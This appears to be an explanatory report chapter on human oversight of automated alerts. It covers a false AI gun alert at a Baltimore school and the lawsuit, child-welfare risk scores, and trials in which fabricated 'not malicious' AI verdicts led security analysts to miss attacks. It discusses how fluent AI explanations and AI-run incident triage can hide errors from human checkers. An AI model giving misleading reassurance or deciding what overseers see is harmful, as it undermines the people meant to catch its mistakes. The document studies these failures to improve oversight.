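The Inspector General reported the following month, and The Baltimore Banner describes the findings. The principal received the alert as a text message, clicked the link to the video, then paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators found that using a phone to zoom in on the student's hand "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". The principal told them she noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to police, who said officers had already cleared the grounds.

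The principal had the picture, but she didn't see that other people had already examined it and found no weapon. The system had sent her that finding, but this is still interface opacity because the cancellation was in a separate message from the picture she was studying.

Unlike a control-room display, a text message can't be changed after it arrives, so a correction has to come as a second message. Someone who opens the link in the first message leaves the conversation where the second appears. Unless the linked page also shows the cancellation, the picture looks the same at 7:17 as it did at 7:04.

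The Inspector General recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. That would help if the app keeps the alert's status visible while the user zooms in. The safest place for the status is across the picture, for example "Cancelled 7:06, no weapon". The students allege that the principal took a screenshot and sent it to the resource officer. A screenshot doesn't update, but one taken after 7:06 would have shown the cancellation if it had been written across the picture.

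### Did she miss the cancellation or override it?

Lon Engel, one of the students' lawyers, blames the principal more directly. He told WMAR-2 News that she had video and photographs and "still overrides the cancellation". Overriding a cancellation normally implies knowing about it, so his account contradicts the Inspector General's.

Engel's co-counsel make a more cautious claim in *Omnilert*, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's summary of the case. They write that the principal sent the screenshot without verifying that the alert was still active. This describes carelessness and is consistent with her having missed the message. IBTimes UK also reports an allegation that she did not acknowledge the cancellation notice, which leaves open whether she had read it.

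The Inspector General's version isn't conclusive either, because it relies at least partly on what the principal told investigators. The best evidence may be when she opened the link. If she opened it at 7:05, the cancellation would have arrived while she was examining the picture, which best fits the finding about zooming. The students allege that she opened the alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation. In that case, both messages were probably already on her phone, and she would have had to pass over the cancellation to reach the alert.

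When she tried to contact the safety staff also matters. If she called them before 7:17 and nobody answered, she had attempted the check that the district expects of administrators, but if she called later, she had already passed the alert to someone who could bring in the police.

### One alert with fifteen recipients

Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. Sending an alert to many people makes it more likely that someone will read it quickly, and one reader is enough for the alert to work. But a cancellation is fully effective only if every recipient reads it.

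In an invented example, each recipient has a 30 per cent chance of reading an alert within a minute and a 5 per cent chance of overlooking its cancellation, independently of the others. With *n* recipients, the chance that at least one reads the alert within a minute is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, and the chance that at least one overlooks the cancellation is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Recipients | Somebody reads the alert within a minute | Somebody overlooks the cancellation |
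|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66% | 14% |
| 5 | 83% | 23% |
| 15 | over 99% | 54% |

Most people who overlook a cancellation will do nothing, so the last column overstates the danger. But increasing the number of recipients from five to fifteen raises the chance that someone reads the alert promptly by 16 percentage points, and the chance that someone is left wrongly believing there is a gun by 31 points. The Inspector General recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts.

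The district could instead send an alert only to its reviewers at first, and tell the principal if they validate it. But in a real attack, she would lose up to two minutes in which she could have locked the doors. As a compromise, the district could tell her immediately but label the message "Under review" and include the reviewer's name and phone number.

Labeling a message "for awareness" doesn't tell the recipient what to do. A principal might see a picture of a student apparently holding a gun and do nothing because of that label. If the gun were real, the principal would face harsh questions. Nurses who get a doubtful sepsis alert are in a similar position.

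### How the doubt disappeared

The alert reached the officers through a chain of people, from the principal to the resource officer, the precinct and the dispatcher. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, citing the technology site Ars Technica, says the principal wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon. In the district's timeline, the first officer was responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. If both accounts are accurate, someone between the principal and the first officer left out the principal's doubt and reported the weapon as a fact.

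The cancellation was not passed along this chain, although ten people in the police department had received the original alert. Omnilert says everyone who received the alert was notified of the cancellation. Engel asks why those ten did not tell the officers on their way to the school. They may not have known that anyone was on the way, since someone who has read a cancellation has little reason to listen for a call about the same alert. According to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the Inspector General also found that the district loses control over an alert once the police are involved.

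The Lawyers' Committee recommends logging cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before they send anyone. This seems the most useful of the proposed remedies, because a call about an alert should go through a dispatcher no matter who started it. With the status already on the dispatcher's screen, the check would take seconds. The Committee would also require dispatchers to tell officers when a call began with an AI alert, and would let no one override a cancellation unless designated reviewers agreed. A school would need an exception to the last rule for a principal who sees a gun herself.

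### The alleged 90 per cent rating

The students allege that the Kenwood alert carried a 90 per cent confidence rating. The Banner's account of the Inspector General's findings does not mention one, and the published accounts don't establish whether the principal saw one. If she did, she could easily have read it as a 90 per cent chance that there was a gun.

The district's record makes it doubtful that a 90 per cent rating meant a nine-in-ten chance of a real gun. The Inspector General found that the system had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1 per cent required notifying the police. If nine in ten alerts with that rating had shown a real gun, and nearly every real gun required notifying the police, such alerts could have made up at most about 1.1 per cent of the total (1 ÷ 0.9). Either the rating was rare or it meant something else, such as how closely the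 object resembled the guns in the software's training images.

Omnilert's staff had approved the Kenwood image before anyone in the district saw it. The company told CBS News that its staff "verified" the image and forwarded it within seconds. But if the other alerts went through the same review, approval was weak evidence that police would be needed. "Verified" may accurately describe the company's procedure, yet a principal who heard the word would probably think somebody had confirmed a gun.

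The students restate the Inspector General's figure as more than 99 per cent false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. Their figure is probably close, but the Inspector General measured how often the police were needed rather than how often the software was right. The two differ slightly because an alert can correctly identify a gun that needs no response, such as one carried by a police officer.

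Engel also claims the county has 12 false positives a day. Spread evenly over 165 schools, that would be about one per school every two weeks. Fewer than 1 per cent of alerts need police, so a typical principal would see one that does less than about once every four years. She would have good reason to doubt any single alert and little practice responding to a real one.

Even 12 false alerts a day does not mean the software is crude. If it checked only one image a second from each of 9,500 cameras, it would check about 820 million images a day and raise a false alert on one in 68 million.

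### Three explanations of one mistake

Accounts differ on why the software flagged Allen. A company spokesperson said the bag looked like a gun because of the lighting on it and other problems with the image. According to the Inspector General's report, the perceived threat came from the position, angle and movement of Allen's hand, and the software did not detect a crisp packet as a threat. The district says all alerts are based on objects.

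These could be partial descriptions of the same event, since a hand at a certain angle with something shiny in it may resemble a hand with a gun, but they suggest different remedies. Better lighting would help with the first problem, but not much if the main trigger is how people hold things. The Baltimore Banner reported that Omnilert declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy. Allen said the police had shown it to him and that it looked like a bag of crisps.

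All four students are Black, and Allen's grandfather believes that race played a part. The Inspector General found no bias in the software. According to the Banner, this was because the software considers a moving object and ignores a person's race or gender. That reason is weak on its own, because software that receives no information about race can still make more mistakes with one group, for instance if it was trained mostly on pictures of people with lighter skin. A better test would compare how often it wrongly flags Black and white students carrying ordinary objects. The finding also concerns only the software. Engel answered "Probably not" when WMAR-2 News asked him whether people would have made the same errors with white students.

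### Why Omnilert accepts false alarms

Responding to the lawsuit, Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that it built the system to send anything that could be a firearm to trained people, because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". If a false alarm takes a reviewer half a minute and a missed gun may lead to deaths, a loose threshold is easy to defend. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* notes that the company also advertises its software's ability to tell guns from telephones and tools, so it presents itself as trying to avoid false alarms too.

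The argument assumes that reviewers will catch each mistake and that it will go no further. In this case they caught it within two minutes, but it still reached the police by another route. When a false alarm can still send armed police to a group of teenagers, the potential harm is far greater than half a minute of lost time, and whoever sets the threshold should take that harm into account.

A loose threshold also protects only against guns that are visible to a camera. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a 16-year-old girl in the cafeteria, wounded another student and then killed himself. The school had Omnilert's software, which raised no alert for his gun. School officials and the company attributed this to where he was relative to the cameras, and the company said the gun was not visible on camera. The software later reacted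 to guns carried by the police.

If that explanation is right, the system would have missed the Antioch gun at any threshold. Accepting more false alarms in Baltimore County doesn't reduce the risk of that kind of miss, but more cameras or a different type of detector might. The district's security measures include Open Gate, a walk-through system at building entrances that doesn't depend on a camera's view. The alerts about police guns also show that an alert can be correct but useless, since everyone at Antioch already knew by then that there had been a shooting.

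### The clarinet in Florida

In December 2025 a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after detection software from ZeroEyes, a competitor of Omnilert, mistook a student's clarinet for a gun. The student, dressed in military-style clothes for a themed day, had been holding it like a rifle. ZeroEyes also has people check images before it sends an alert, and they passed this one on. Police then hurried to the school.

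Sam Alaimo, a founder of ZeroEyes, told the *Washington Post* that the company did not think it had made an error. He defended the decision by saying it was better to be safe than sorry. The school's principal asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon.

The Florida alert is somewhat easier to defend as reasonable than the one at Kenwood. By the company's account, the student was imitating what the software looks for, whereas Allen was eating. The police in Florida also responded to the supplier's alert without anyone having overlooked a cancellation. But the people who received the alert still had to act as though there might be a rifle in the building, when nobody had one.

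Whether either alert was an error depends on what the supplier promised. An alert for a clarinet held like a rifle is correct if the supplier promised to report anything that may be a gun, but wrong if it promised to report only guns. Omnilert said in 2025 that its system had "operated as designed" at Kenwood, and it also denied that its software had failed to recognise the gun at Antioch. A supplier can say this sincerely, but a standard that counts false alarms as successes and excludes guns out of the cameras' view leaves few outcomes that count as failures. A school district would learn more from knowing how many alerts showed a real gun and how many known guns produced no alert.

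### How the parties assign responsibility

In 2025, Omnilert maintained that its role ended when the district resolved the alert. A year later it apologised to the students for the fear they felt, but maintained that human review had worked and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". That rule is sensible, but the company's notifications are one way people learn of a cancellation. If the district chose text messages over the app, it and Omnilert share responsibility for that arrangement.

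The district also defended the system at first. Its superintendent said that the program had sent an alert for people to check, as it was supposed to. In its statement of 28 October, the district mainly proposed reminders and training so that staff would follow existing protocols. The Inspector General's findings make it harder to blame the problem on staff forgetting their instructions. Investigators heard that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but couldn't verify this because the district provided no attendance logs. There had been few meetings about the alerts, and nobody had received individual training. UA.News reports that, according to the Inspector General, the Kenwood principal had no Omnilert training.

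The district accepted the recommendations, which included training executive staff and police twice a year, and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November. It also said the report affirmed its own account. The report did confirm that staff had cancelled the alert and that the principal missed the cancellation, but the district's October statement had not mentioned zooming, text messages or missing logs.

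The principal only partly fits Elish's concept of a moral crumple zone. She did not design the messages or choose their recipients, and she may never have had training. But the software could not send police after an alert was cancelled, and her report started the response. The students also allege that she and the resource officer exchanged joking messages afterwards, with laughing emojis. Those messages may affect how a jury sees her, but they are not evidence of what she had noticed at 7:17.

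Police officials said officers responded proportionally to the information they had, according to Particle.news' *False AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag Prompts Review of School Surveillance*. The students dispute this and allege that the officers had the picture but did not review it before drawing their guns. If so, someone could have checked it on the way to the school, as the safety staff had done within two minutes.

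### The lawsuit

The four students sued on 17 November 2026 in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. The defendants are Omnilert, the county, its Board of Education, and individual school and police officials. The officials include the district's executive director of school safety, one of the three people who correctly cancelled the alert. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) quotes the students' accusation that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". Their claims include unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence. The district and the police declined to comment, and Omnilert said it would respond in court. No court had ruled on the allegations when the press reported the filing.

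The claim about the search may depend on whose knowledge counts. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that officers may stop a person based on another department's bulletin if whoever issued it had reasonable suspicion. If the issuer did not, the stop is unlawful, though the officers who relied on the bulletin may have a good-faith defence. The resource officer at Kenwood could cite a principal and a picture, but the students could respond that a police officer had helped cancel the alert 11 minutes earlier and that nine others were on the list. A court would have to decide whether a department can have reasonable suspicion based on an alert that one of its own officers had already rejected.

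Causation will probably be the hardest thing for the students to prove against Omnilert. The company can argue that the district caught the mistake and that district staff and the police caused everything that followed. The students' best reply may be that a supplier that sends a picture of a suspected gunman to 15 people should foresee that one of them will forward it after the alert is canceled. Engel has also mentioned product liability, which could bring in the design of the notification as well as the accuracy of the detector.

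The students want compensatory and punitive damages. They also want an order barring the county and its schools from using Gun Detect or comparable systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law lists no maximum false-alarm rate among these conditions, so the district could meet them with the same software and the same number of false alerts.

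## Experiments on what operators are shown and whom people hold responsible

The cases so far suggest that operators would make fewer mistakes if they could see more of the system's information, such as whether an alert had been cancelled or a blood count was missing. But one accident can't show how the same people would have acted with a different screen. Researchers have to compare people who saw different information, or at least compare decisions made when the system was right with those made when it was wrong.

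### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

A software fault made such a comparison possible in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff there take calls about possible child abuse and neglect and decide after each one whether a social worker should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave these screeners a tool that uses public records to predict whether the authorities will later remove a child from home or someone will call about the child again. The screener sees one score from 1 to 20. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the tool labels the investigation mandatory, and a screener who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval.

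The fault made database queries return zeros for some of the score's inputs, so screeners saw wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the tool should have shown and compared it with the screeners' decisions on 11,802 calls in which the screener had a real choice.

The screeners clearly paid attention to the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58 per cent of the calls that would have counted as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71 per cent. But they also overrode the tool, and did so more often when its label was wrong. They chose to investigate 66 per cent of all the calls it labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those it labelled mandatory by mistake.

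Screeners did even better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. The social workers who then visited these families mostly confirmed the screeners' judgement. They offered services to more than half of the families whose score was too low, but to only 15 per cent of the others in that range.

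This doesn't prove that the screeners noticed any errors. Families with worse histories probably prompt more alarming calls, and a screener who hears an alarming call is likely to order an investigation whatever the score. Anyone who weighs wrong scores against other good evidence will correct some of them without knowing they are wrong.

Checking a score against other evidence only works if that evidence is independent of the score. The screeners had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct history when the tool had wrongly counted it as zero. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no such independent check, because their only other evidence was a missing reply that the system had already used.

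The tool did not explain its score or display the facts behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that displaying those facts might have led screeners to discover the fault. It might also have led them to stop opening the full records, and then they would have missed more families at risk.

The researchers couldn't test this because they studied past decisions. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, so the study provides less evidence about large errors. Even the correct score is only a prediction, so a screener who departed from it wasn't necessarily wrong.

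### Attacks that AI called harmless

Researchers have run randomised experiments in computer security. Analysts in a *security operations centre* review alerts about possible attacks on an organisation's computers, and most alerts are harmless. They also check emails that employees have reported as *phishing*, an attempt to trick the reader into revealing a password or opening a dangerous file.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft AI agent with 167 professional analysts, who each classified 25 real emails. A control group of 52 worked without AI. Another 56 started with the emails that the agent had classified as malicious, saw its verdict on each email, and could open a short justification. The remaining 59 received the emails in the same order but didn't know that an AI had sorted them.

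The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some. In each queue, one malicious email carried the verdict "not malicious", with a plausible justification, and one harmless email carried the verdict "malicious".

Analysts who saw a false reassurance about an attack missed it 46 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for the control group. False warnings had no clear effect: 54 per cent of analysts who saw one wrongly called the email malicious, compared with 48 per cent of the control group. The reassurance probably had more effect because it gave analysts a reason to stop looking, whereas a warning gave them something to look for.

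The analysts had some reason to rely on these verdicts, because Bono had told them that 95 per cent of the agent's harmless verdicts were correct. The verdicts also prevented many false alarms. When the agent rightly called an email harmless, 86 per cent of analysts who saw the verdict agreed, while 65 per cent of the control group judged the same kind of email harmless. But when every email in a pile gets the same verdict, the verdict can't help analysts find the one attack among them. It makes them more likely to call every email harmless, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

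Bono concludes that showing analysts the emails the agent has judged harmless has little benefit, and Microsoft's product closes these emails automatically. The experiment's error rates allow a rough comparison of the alternatives. Suppose employees report 500 emails, 100 of them malicious, and the agent judges 400 harmless, including 20 of the malicious ones.

| What happens to the 400 emails | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Harmless emails called malicious |
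|---|---|---|---|
| Software closes them | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Analysts review them and see the verdict | 11 | 9 | 53 |
| Analysts review them without the verdict | 17 | 3 | 133 |

At about two minutes per email, reviewing all 400 would take roughly 12 hours with the verdict and 16 without it. Many organisations might decide that this isn't worth the time, particularly as Bono found that the agent let analysts identify 3 to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Most of that gain came from not having to read the harmless ones. The experiment suggests that human review loses much of its value when the reviewer sees the verdict first, but it doesn't show that review is useless.

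Bono works for Microsoft. Each analyst saw only one attack with a false verdict, and the agent had classified these emails correctly before Bono changed its answers. An attack that the agent misclassified on its own might also deceive more people, whether or not they saw a verdict.

Another trial looks more favourable to AI. Dropzone AI, which sells an investigation tool, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, randomly assigned 148 analysts to investigate two simulated alerts with or without the tool. According to SC Media's *AI-assisted SOC analysts up to 61% faster, 29% more accurate, study finds*, analysts with the tool reached the right conclusion 97 per cent of the time for one alert and 85 per cent for the other, compared with 68 and 65 per cent without it. They were also about twice as fast. Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) presents this as evidence of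 what such tools can do for security centres. The trial is decent evidence that good advice helps, as Bono also found, but SC Media describes no scenario in which the tool gave wrong advice.

### Summaries between analysts and alerts

Many analysts now read an AI's account of an alert before they see the records behind it. CNews' *Positive Technologies и ИТМО* (2026) reports that a Russian security company and a university surveyed products that collect and analyse security records. Of 20 products from outside Russia, 17 had AI assistants that help with searches, write summaries and analyse incidents. Only seven of the 17 clearly offered AI that responds to an attack.

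Some systems also decide which incidents a person will see. Positive Technologies, the company behind that survey, claims that its product closes 68 per cent of incidents by itself, according to CNews' *Каскад ИИ-моделей MaxPatrol O2 закрывает две трети инцидентов без участия человека* (2026). For the rest, analysts get a verdict, an explanation and a list of events, with each fact linked to the original record. The company cites more than 98 per cent agreement with another of its services, whose verdicts analysts have checked. High agreement alone does not show that the product catches attacks, because if only 1 incident in 100 were an attack, a system that closed everything would be right 99 per cent of the time.

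In December 2026 another company, NeuBird AI, launched a system that puts an AI agent in charge of handling an incident and brings in people when it needs their judgement. The company's president said that some customers had been getting millions of alerts a day (Stevens, 2026, *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*). Nobody can read that many, but if the agent decides when to involve someone, people won't notice a problem that the agent misses, which is also the weakness of suppression rules.

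*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) cites a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which fully automatic summaries often omitted critical details or introduced factual errors. Summaries that analysts and AI wrote together took less effort and were easier to read.

Antipov (2026) points out in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* that an AI can't know whether a suspicious program contacted an outside server if the network log never arrived. A finding of no signs of attack may then mean only that the AI had nothing to examine.

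*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested five ways of using AI to investigate 1,247 alerts, of which 225 were attacks. Depending on the approach, 97 to 208 of the attack investigations included at least one search that returned nothing. The AI was especially likely to dismiss an attack when it had retrieved no records at all, and all five approaches missed the same 26 attacks. The paper's own system, which kept searching until it found some records, passed 23 of those 26 to an analyst.

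An analyst who reads "no evidence of an attack" needs to know which searches the AI ran and which came back empty. Even a long, clear summary creates interface opacity if the system has that information and the summary leaves it out.

Security practitioners seem aware of the danger. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), participants worried more about relying too much on AI than about AI inventing facts, and they largely insisted on keeping a person involved. Many were still very willing to adopt AI, and cited pressure from competitors. Like the passenger reviewers in the European Union, their analysts may then have to answer for checks they have little time to do.

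### Why an explanation can hide a mistake

Designers often add an explanation to an AI's verdict so that the operator can catch its errors. But an explanation is also an argument for the verdict, and a language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong one. Bono's false justifications consisted of general statements that applied equally well to a harmless email and to an attack imitating it, so an analyst could accept every statement and still not know which of the two they were looking at.

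*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises older experiments with mixed results. Explanations can make people rely too much on AI, but they reduce this over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. If the explanation is that a link leads to the company's real website, an analyst can check it in seconds, but if it is that the email looks like normal marketing, the analyst has to redo the whole assessment to check it.

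People may also judge explanations by the wrong features. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with help from AI, found that the features that made people trust an explanation differed from those that predicted a correct answer. But teams that began with a correct answer switched to a wrong one only 1.7 per cent of the time, while teams missed 3.9 per cent of their chances to benefit from the AI's help. When the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, however, they misled teams more than 10 per cent of the time. An operator who asks a second AI to check the first may therefore become more confident in a mistake if both make it.

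*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. When people saw the AI's top two answers, their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had got right. On questions it had got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could easily be chance. The paper treats this as over-reliance and reports that people adopted the AI's wrong answers more often than not. That seems fair, but they were no less accurate on these questions than without help, so the AI probably misled them mainly on questions they would have got wrong anyway.

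Expertise may offer some protection against automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks similar to their own work, while many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the outcome. The Allegheny screeners fit this pattern, but false reassurance strongly affected Bono's participants, who were also professionals.

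Bono's analysts also had a folder with each email's text, links and attachments, so access to evidence alone can't explain the difference. But they had to open and search the folder, and part of their pay depended on speed. A screener in Allegheny County had to listen to the call anyway, so she got some evidence independent of the score without extra effort.

In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a more favourable view of AI. A hospital adds the same kind of extra work when it makes a nurse find a doctor before she can override an alert.

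### Confidence, evidence and deciding first

In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) compared four ways to display an AI's recommendation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each display.

| What accompanied the recommendation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert |
|---|---|---|
| A confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 |
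| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 |
| A statement of what would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 |
| A confidence bar, with reasons one click away | 82% | 19.1 |

Written reasons were the fastest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them without question. Participants spent more time on statements such as "if the sender were not on a list of known threats, this alert would have lower priority" and found them more tiring. The two most accurate displays did not differ significantly.

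These figures are at best a rough guide. All four displays included an explanation, so the experiment can't show that any of them is better than a display without one. Rajhans also doesn't report separate results for cases where the AI was wrong. The study was small, and Rajhans works for a company that sells security software.

The confidence bar's low score is still a useful warning, because a percentage is the easiest form of uncertainty to display. An operator can use it to judge how often to doubt the system, but not what to doubt in a particular case. Some participants admitted that they glanced at the bar and rarely looked further. Rajhans recommends more specific messages, for example that the model's training data did not include this type of device.

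Earlier experiments summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice can also reduce over-reliance. This is hard to apply to alerts, because the alert is itself advice, and without it the operator wouldn't look. But a designer can delay the rest of the message. A school reviewer could see the picture before the highlighted object and the confidence rating, and a passenger reviewer could see the booking before the priority. A security centre could remove the AI's verdict from a sample of the emails it labelled harmless. All of this takes time, so it would probably be useless to a Patriot crew with one minute. On Bono's figures, it would also produce more false alarms.

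Banstola and colleagues tried to make the evidence easier to check. Two doctoral students worked as analysts in a university's security centre for about 14 months and built an AI assistant that searched the same records as the other analysts, followed the same steps and drafted a report in the usual format. The researchers later added a screenshot of the page for each lookup. During the last four months, experienced analysts could choose to use the assistant on real alerts. They reused its output in more than 90 per cent of cases, and the researchers estimate that the heaviest users saved 30 to 50 per cent of their time.

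The researchers conclude that analysts adopted the assistant mainly because they could verify its work. That is plausible, but reusing a draft isn't evidence of verification, because an analyst could paste it into the report without checking it. The study also had no control group, and the analysts had volunteered. The assistant could only read records, so it couldn't damage the university's systems, but an analyst who accepted a wrong draft could still close the case on a real attack.

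### Three months of checking an AI tutor

A clear screen helps little if the operator has stopped paying attention, and most experiments, which last about an hour, are too short to show this. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant discussed exercises with 159 students, and the tutors read records of the conversations and gave feedback on at least five a week.

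The researchers attended the tutors' weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave them four questionnaires. The tutors generally felt free to work as they liked and didn't find the workload excessive. They disliked the repetition, the lack of contact with students and colleagues, and not knowing whether their corrections had any effect. In response, the researchers made six changes to the interface. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to review, which made the work more interesting, and a feature for sharing examples gave them a sense of community.

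The tutors still doubted whether their feedback mattered, with good reason. The lecturer wanted to assess the quality of the feedback first, so the feedback changed the assistant only once during the study. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better screen can't make up for a missing connection between a reviewer's corrections and what happens next. Officers who screen air passengers have a similar problem, because the police rarely tell them whether a hit was right.

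The study had only eight tutors and no comparison group, so it can't show how common these reactions are. It also didn't measure whether the new interface helped tutors catch more errors, and missed errors put nobody in danger. The study is useful because it shows a cause of poor oversight that a short experiment on screens would miss.

### Blame from observers and from oneself

Observers seem to blame a person more than a machine when both make mistakes. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. If only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both had, they blamed the machine less.

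This supports Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone better than newspaper coverage of Three Mile Island does, because the participants knew that the machine had also failed. But they were judging short stories rather than real people. So were the mock jurors who punished radiologists for disagreeing with a correct AI, though in one case they became more lenient after learning how often the AI was wrong. Blame may therefore depend partly on what observers know about the system's record.

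Operators' own sense of responsibility also affects how they work. Cummings feared that a machine's advice would act as a moral buffer and make people feel less answerable. Requiring people to account for their decisions to others may help, since De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who had to do so showed less automation bias.

Accountability can encourage operators to check alerts only if there is something to check and they have permission to act on what they find. Making a nurse more accountable without giving her more authority to override alerts would probably make her rely more on the system.

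*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) describes this mismatch between accountability and authority. The researchers interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management about the software they used. The doctors treated its output as advice and made the final decision themselves. Bank staff had to explain loan refusals that a system had issued, so they answered to customers for decisions they hadn't made. In the management group, the software's schedule or recommendation had become the expected course of action, even where nobody had formally given it authority.

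By that reasoning, the same sepsis alert can be advice to a doctor and an order to a nurse whose hospital has a strict protocol. An assessment of who controls a system should therefore consider what each person is allowed to do about its output, not just whether a human is involved. Lee and colleagues interviewed a small, varied group, so their categories are more useful for spotting such arrangements than for estimating how many workers are in them.

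### Drivers who apologise for the software

A field study of bus-like shared taxis in South Korea shows that much of this burden can go unrecorded. For *Frontstage Mediation Work*, Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 drivers for Shucle, a service whose software assigns several passengers to one vehicle and keeps changing the route. The software tries to serve the whole group efficiently, so a decision can be correct by that standard and still make one passenger late.

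Passengers complain to the driver. One driver said, "I apologize like I'm the one who's late." Others watched passengers in the mirror when a detour appeared on the screen, to judge who was about to get angry. Drivers also had to explain routes that nobody had explained to them. Some told passengers that another rider had joined, and others said that the route was the most efficient overall. These were guesses based on experience and could be wrong.

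Drivers sometimes changed how they carried out the software's decisions. They took shortcuts or let people out near their stop, and one admitted driving faster to make up for delays. The system's log may record that the driver left the route, but not that a passenger had begged to get out or that the schedule had become impossible. Drivers could appear disobedient for departing from the software, but following it could earn them bad ratings from passengers, which also count in their evaluations.

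These drivers were carrying out instructions, not judging whether an alarm was true. The researchers also relied on drivers' accounts and did not observe the rides. But the gap in the records matters for alerts too. A log that shows when a nurse dismissed an alert but not why will make her look careless if she was wrong. Sohn and colleagues warn against solving this with more surveillance, which would give frontline staff another set of measurements to answer for.

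### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such policies often protect institutions more than the people affected. He compared what 41 of them require of human overseers with evidence on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people generally can't recognise a system's errors and correct them reliably, though the policies require them to.

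If that is right, the rules cause harm of their own. An agency criticized for using a flawed system can reply that a person makes the final decision, as the rules require. This makes the system seem acceptable without fixing it. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame that same person, which moves accountability from the institutions that chose the system to the operator who had to use it.

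Before an institution adopts a system, Green would require it to justify using an algorithm for the task at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and reject the plan.

The best reply is that human oversight sometimes works. Allegheny's screeners corrected for wrong scores before the county knew about the errors, and Baltimore County's safety staff cancelled a false gun alert within two minutes. Without such people, more errors would get through while the institution gathered evidence. The law can also place duties on institutions themselves, and the EU's AI Act requires employers to give overseers training and authority.

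Green could accept most of this, because he doesn't propose to remove every human reviewer. The successful examples also support his demand for evidence about each arrangement. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners did well with a phone call, full records and experience of working without a score, but their finding doesn't show that someone with only the score would do as well. Faas and colleagues similarly argue that a person who routinely approves every output provides no oversight.

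Bono's experiment is a harder test for both sides. Making analysts confirm every email that the AI had labeled harmless would look like a safeguard, but by his figures the analysts would miss nearly half of the attacks among those emails, and the decisions would be recorded under their names. If the software closed the emails by itself, it would be much clearer that the company had chosen to accept the risk, but all of those attacks would get through. Making accountability clearer would therefore let more attacks succeed, unless the company used some of the time saved to have people review a sample of the emails without seeing the AI's verdict.

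Ji adds that debates about oversight tend to focus on the operator and neglect the person the decision affects. Even an excellent reviewer can't help that person if they have no way to question the result. Public review of the kind Green proposes would give some of those people a say before the system is in use, but it depends on institutions being willing to reveal their mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues could study the fault in Allegheny County only because the county was open about it. They write that such openness is uncommon, although such faults are fairly common.
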